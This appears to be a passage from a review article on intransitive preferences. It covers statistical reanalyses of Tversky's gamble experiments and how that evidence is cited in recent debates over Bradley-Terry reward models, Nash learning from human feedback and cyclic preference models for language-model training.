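Meanwhile, the statistical evidence that Tversky's eight students had intransitive preferences had weakened. In 2014 Daniel Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, who had worked on the triangle inequality test, calculated Bayes factors for each student. A Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that two models give to the data, with each probability averaged over the parameter values its model allows. They compared each condition with a model that leaves all ten choice rates free, and found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six students and against the triangle inequality for three (participants 1, 3 and 6).

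Ranyard and colleagues then applied a more accurate version of the corrected significance test, which rejected weak stochastic transitivity for the same three students, with p-values of .01, .02 and .02. They regard this result as replacing Iverson and Falmagne's finding of a single violation, which came from a more conservative test.

They also fitted a simplified additive difference model, first published by Ranyard and other colleagues in 2020. It makes the rate of choosing the higher payoff depend only on d, the number of steps between two gambles. For participant 1 the rate is

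P = σ(2.52 − 0.98d),

where σ is the logistic function, as in the Bradley-Terry model. At one step this gives σ(1.54), or about 0.82. The full set of predictions is close to the student's average rates:

| Steps apart | Model | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The predicted rate crosses one half between two and three steps, which produces the cycles. The model has only two parameters and a misfit of 33.73, and leaving all ten rates free reduces the misfit only to 31.75. A version with a sudden threshold, like the semiorder, has three parameters and fits worse, with a misfit of 42.81. The two-parameter model's fitted rates also narrowly violate the triangle inequality. In the model, a beats c 64 percent of the time and c beats e equally often, so a should beat e at least 27 percent of the time, but the model gives 20 percent.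 With 20 choices per pair, a violation this small is hard to detect, which may be why the significance test and the Bayes factor give conflicting results for participant 1.

Ranyard and colleagues extended the analysis to four replications, making 116 people in all. They counted Bayesian support for a model as strong if its Bayes factor was above 3 in comparison with free choice rates. A difference model that violates weak stochastic transitivity had strong support for 41 people (35 percent), and one that violates the triangle inequality had strong support for 27 (23 percent). Of the 41, the gradual model did better for 31 and the threshold model for only 4, with no clear result for the other 6, so most of these people do not seem to follow the semiorder.

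The percentages need some care because Tversky and Henry Montgomery screened their participants. The 116 people include 26 who were sent home after the pretest and have no usable data, and 13 who were kept because they had already shown signs of a cycle. In the three studies without screening, 31 of 77 people (40 percent) violated weak stochastic transitivity and 20 (26 percent) violated the triangle inequality. The share of people who violated the weak condition also varied widely, from 4 of 18 in Regenwetter and colleagues' replication to 16 of 30 in a study by Tobias Kalenscher and colleagues.

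These shares are much higher than Birnbaum and Gutierrez's 1 to 6 percent, partly because they measure something different. Ranyard and colleagues work from choice rates and assume independent choices, so a person whose ranking drifts over several weeks can count as violating weak stochastic transitivity. Bayes factors also favour a model that makes precise predictions, and this one was built for these gambles, so strong support for it is not always strong evidence against a mixture of transitive orders. For 15 people, the best-supported model of all those compared violates weak stochastic transitivity but satisfies the triangle inequality, so a mixture of transitive orders could produce the same choice rates.

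The violations are at least partly predictable. Ranyard and colleagues used pretests, or the same people's choices in another part of the experiment, to identify 29 people they expected to violate weak stochastic transitivity. A difference model that predicts such violations fitted best for 19 of them, but for only 4 of 31 people who were not expected to violate it. The pattern is evidently a stable trait of some people, although a stable mixture of rankings would also be predictable.

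Regenwetter and colleagues have shown that most people's choices between these gambles are compatible with changing but transitive rankings. Cyclic preferences can produce the same choice rates, however, so this does not establish that changing rankings are the cause. Changing rankings alone also have difficulty explaining the choices of participants 3 and 6. The two people in Birnbaum's 2021 study who kept repeating a cycle are stronger evidence of intransitivity, because the cycle appears directly in their answers within each session.

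## Tversky's paper in the argument over reward models, 2023 to 2026

### What the citing papers take from Tversky

Tversky's paper entered this literature as a source for the open question of whether people have non-transitive preferences. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024, first posted in 2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues cite it only to say that researchers have long studied this question. They propose replacing the reward model with a pairwise preference model, which takes two responses together and predicts which one people prefer. Such a model can represent a cycle of preferences. They add that pooled preferences can form a cycle even if every individual's are transitive, so their case does not depend on Tversky's result.

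Later papers cite Tversky with more confidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, cite him for the claim that a single ordering may not reflect "the intransitive or stochastic nature of human judgments". Randomness alone doesn't count against the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts how often each option is chosen. They also cite Munos and colleagues on intransitive preferences, although that paper had left open whether individuals have them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, go further, citing the same two sources for the claim that human preferences "often exhibit intransitive, cyclic patterns". Tversky's paper does not support "often", since he designed the options to produce cycles and screened his participants. Huang and colleagues also cite him on feedback from people who differ from one another, but he studied each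 person's repeated choices.

Chawla and colleagues come closer to Tversky's theory and cite him for comparisons along several dimensions. But they list such comparisons among the ways transitive preferences can look intransitive, whereas in Tversky's additive difference model the person's preferences actually form a cycle.

The argument against reward models is that people's choices form cycles, that one score per response cannot express a cycle, and that reward models therefore misdescribe people. It is a mathematical fact that such scores cannot express a cycle, but the evidence that people's choices form cycles comes from some individuals choosing between specially built gambles. The conclusion follows only if cycles also occur when people compare model responses, and are common enough to matter.

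### A single score fitted to participant 1

Participant 1's choices in Tversky's first experiment show how badly a single score can fail. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that when every pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry ranking is the same as the Borda ranking, which orders options by their total success against all the others. Each sum below is the total of Participant 1's choice rates for one gamble. The scores, centred on zero, are a new calculation from those rates, not a published result.

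| Gamble | Sum of choice rates | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2.05 | 0.04 |
| b | 2.15 | 0.12 |
| c | 1.85 | −0.12 |
| d | 1.95 | −0.04 |
| e | 2.00 | 0.00 |

With scores this close together, the model predicts that the student will choose a over e 51 percent of the time, but the student did so 15 percent of the time. In seven of the ten pairs, the model gives the higher score to the gamble the student chose less often. Its average loss is 0.691, compared with 0.693 for coin tossing and 0.562 for a model free to match all ten rates. On the measure of misfit that Ranyard and colleagues used, the Bradley-Terry model has a value of about 83 with four adjustable scores, while their gradual difference model has a value of 33.73 with two parameters.

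These figures stay the same if the student's choices came from a mixture of transitive orders, because the fit depends only on the choice rates. Such a mixture can violate the Bradley-Terry model even without a majority cycle, so showing that individuals are transitive would not show that the model fits. Suppose a person ranks three options xyz 60 percent of the time and yzx 40 percent of the time. This person chooses x over y at a rate of 0.6, y over z every time, and x over z at a rate of 0.6. The Bradley-Terry model implies strong stochastic transitivity, which would require the last rate to be 1.

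The remedy depends on why the preferences appear intransitive. If a person's ranking changes with the circumstances, a reward model that takes the circumstances as an input could give accurate scores in each case. Adding such inputs won't help if the person's preferences are cyclic even when the circumstances are fixed.

### Cycles among annotators

Pooled judgments can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are transitive, as Condorcet showed with an example of three voters. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that scores can reproduce the majority preference in every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Reproducing majority preferences is a weaker requirement than fitting the Bradley-Terry model, since the scores only have to put the responses in the right order.

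They then prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. They assume at least three annotators, who each strictly rank all the responses, and they draw the rankings from a Luce model. In this model, each response has a positive utility. The ranking forms from the top down, and each remaining response takes the next place with probability proportional to its utility.

A majority cycle becomes more likely as the number of responses grows. When three annotators rank three responses of equal utility, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or 5.6 percent. Thirty responses can be divided into ten triples that share no responses and whose orders are independent, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)^10, or 43 percent. With 300 responses, it is above 99 percent.

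But under this Luce model, an annotator ranks one response above another with the Bradley-Terry probability u/(u + u′), where u and u′ are the responses' utilities. If the utilities differ and the number of responses is fixed, adding annotators makes a majority cycle less and less likely. The theorem therefore shows that a small panel's votes over many responses will contain cycles even when the Bradley-Terry model describes the wider population exactly. Cycles that persist in a large population require a different pattern of opinion, such as Condorcet's three equal groups, and the theorem does not establish how common such patterns are.

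### Measured cycles in models and people

Researchers have measured how often language models acting as judges produce cycles when they compare responses. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, collected 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, but ran their transitivity test on three models. The violation rate was 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found intransitive choices in 10.8 percent of samples for a small Llama-3 judge and 7.6 percent for a larger one.

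Rates of this size do not refute the Bradley-Terry model. Choice rates of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.845 satisfy the model exactly, yet independent choices at those rates form a cycle about 15 percent of the time. Jahan and colleagues asked each question three times and took the majority answer, which reduced random variation, but repetition does not remove a consistent bias. Swapping the order of the two answers lowered the accuracy of Gemini-2.5 and Llama-4 by about two percentage points and barely affected GPT-4o, which also had the fewest violations.

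Most of the human preferences in the collection could not have contained a cycle anyway. By far the largest source is SHP-2, a data set built from online discussions, which treats one comment as preferred to another if it was posted later but has a higher score. Preferences derived from a single set of scores are always transitive. Measuring cycles in human preferences would require the same annotators to compare every pair in a set of at least three responses, preferably more than once.

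Chawla and colleagues have stronger evidence of structure in models' choices. They had seven open-weight models choose repeatedly between every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks: picking the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit. In nearly all cases, the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than a single noisy ordering could explain. The violations remained when the researchers held the wording and order of the options fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

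Their alternative is a mixture of Bradley-Terry models:

P(x,y) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(sₖ(x) − sₖ(y))].

Component k applies with probability πₖ and has its own scores sₖ. With probability αₖ, the choice is a coin toss and doesn't depend on those scores. Chawla and colleagues tested the mixture by fitting it to some pairs and predicting the choices in others. In most cases, it did at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model.

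A model with several orderings does not necessarily have several sets of values. In the city task, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in the dominant one, which looks like confusion about a fact. The mixture also does not account for every violation. Gemma 4 31B needed only one component for the runaway-car dilemmas, yet its choices there still violated strong stochastic transitivity.

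For comparison, Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment with the same kind of dilemma. A component with 59 percent of the weight favors protecting children and pregnant women, and one with 26 percent favors protecting doctors and executives. A third, with 15 percent, has no clear pattern. Because the data pool many people's answers, they are evidence that opinions vary, not that any one person's preferences form cycles. They also concern choices between pedestrians rather than model responses.

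### The Nash objective

Munos and colleagues train a language model directly on the predictions of a pairwise preference model. They treat training as a game in which two language models each try to produce the response that people prefer. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, at which neither player can do better by changing strategy. In symbols, they look for the policy π, a rule giving the probability of each response, that solves

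max over π, min over π′ of P(π,π′),

where P(π,π′) is the chance that people prefer a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. The solution wins at least half the time against any opponent. During training, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the model before training, and the predicted preference serves as the reward.

Their main example has three equal groups of people. One prefers y₂ to y₁, another prefers y₁ to y₃, and the third prefers y₃ to y₂, while each is indifferent between the other pairs. If indifferent people choose either response half the time, each of these three preferences holds in two thirds of comparisons. A model that always produces y₁ therefore loses to one that always produces y₂. A model that produces each response a third of the time wins an average of (1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3)/3 = 1/2 of its comparisons against any single response, so no model can beat it.

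If the group preferring y₂ to y₁ shrinks to 29.3 percent and the others grow to 35.3 percent each, a Bradley-Terry reward model gives y₁ a slightly higher score than the others. A language model that only maximises this reward will always produce y₁, although people still prefer y₂ to it 65 percent of the time. The Nash solution produces y₁ and y₂ 35.3 percent of the time each and y₃ 29.3 percent. In practice the contrast is smaller, because developers usually penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. If all pairs appear equally often, the scores of y₁ and y₂ differ by only about 0.08. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training would multiply the odds of y₁ against y₂ by about 2.2, so the model would still produce both.

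The Nash solution does not give each group its share either. In the example, the group that shrinks has no preference about y₃, yet y₃ is the response that becomes rarer. Kim and colleagues object that with only two responses, the Nash solution produces the more popular one every time, even if the preference is only 50.1 to 49.9 percent. They also point out that moving a response up in people's rankings can reduce its probability under the Nash solution.

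Applied to participant 1's choice rates, the Nash objective would select gambles a and d 32 percent of the time each, b and c 12 percent each, and e 11 percent. This too is a new calculation. Gamble e has the highest expected value but gets the smallest share, because the objective treats all of the participant's choices as preferences, including any that came from overlooking small differences in the chance of winning.

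### The General Preference Model

A pairwise preference model has to examine each pair separately, so comparing 100 responses takes 4,950 evaluations. Zhang and colleagues designed their General Preference Model to represent cycles while processing each response only once. It gives each response a list of numbers, v, instead of a single score. In the simplest version the list has two numbers, v = (p,q), and the log-odds of x over y are

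p(x)q(y) − q(x)p(y).

Swapping x and y changes only the sign, as it should. If q is the same for every response, the formula becomes a constant times p(x) − p(y), which is the Bradley-Terry model.

Each response can be drawn as an arrow from the origin. One response beats another if the shorter turn from its arrow to the other's is anticlockwise. Three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart, therefore form a cycle. If each arrow is about 0.89 long, each response beats the next two thirds of the time.

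Longer lists add up several such terms, and Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough lists can reproduce any set of pairwise log-odds. However, the length their theorem guarantees grows with the number of responses, and the theorem doesn't show how well the model predicts new comparisons. They report nearly perfect accuracy on a cyclic data set of their own, where Bradley-Terry models did no better than guessing. That is to be expected, since a balanced cycle forces all the Bradley-Terry scores to be equal. Their model also did better than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, but that test checks whether a model picks the better response in separate pairs, and a single pair cannot contain a cycle.

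Huang and colleagues point out that the General Preference Model cannot always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. Suppose three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. With two numbers per response, each response is an arrow in the plane, and the fourth arrow would need the other three within the half-circle on its anticlockwise side. But arrows that form a cycle surround the origin, so no half-circle contains them all. More numbers per response can handle this case, but for any fixed number, the same problem arises with some cycle. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary Bradley-Terry score to the cyclic term, so that a response can beat all the others if its score is high enough. Their combined model learned faster and more accurately than the General Preference Model on synthetic data that mixed rankings with cycles. They built those cycles themselves,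 so the test shows that the model can learn cycles but is not evidence that people's preferences contain them.

### The case for keeping the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model can be useful without being true. It smooths the data by estimating each response's score from every comparison that involves it, and it can then predict comparisons that nobody has made. For 100 responses, it has 99 adjustable scores, whereas estimating each pair separately would require 4,950 rates. If most judgments roughly follow a ranking, having fewer numbers to estimate may matter more than describing a few cycles accurately.

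*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) supports this view. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained eight reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss alone, mainly on 26 million selected comparisons. Their best model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 88.6 across seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open reward model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Among existing reward models built on Gemma-2-27B, they found that those with altered losses did worse on average than the original, though they caution that this may not hold for other models.

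Better data made a large difference. The average score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 when annotators judged comparisons from the conversation and the two responses alone, and to 74.2 when they also had detailed guidelines, search engines and other tools. Taking the comparisons that the selection process had rejected and adding them to the training data with their labels reversed improved the final model further, so many of the original labels were probably wrong.

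If people would correct a cycle in their preferences once they noticed it, a reward model arguably should not reproduce it, and the Bradley-Terry model's inability to do so is an advantage. Most of Tversky's student subjects thought preferences should be transitive, but one found the semiorder reasonable, so people will not necessarily want to correct a cycle.

Even if they do, we cannot learn how they would correct it by fitting a single score. Participant 1 might decide to go by payoff and rank a first, or by expected value and rank e first. The Bradley-Terry fit puts b first and gives all five gambles nearly equal scores, which follows neither principle. To find the corrected preference, we would have to ask the student again.

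A cycle in preferences pooled from several annotators may contain no mistake to correct. Each of Condorcet's voters has a consistent ranking and could keep it after any amount of reflection, but the majority preferences would still form a cycle. Liu, Zeng and colleagues accept that a single reward model may not capture conflicting preferences and that their annotation guidelines may lose minority views. Their benchmarks are unlikely to detect this loss, because they mostly test whether a model picks the response already marked as better.
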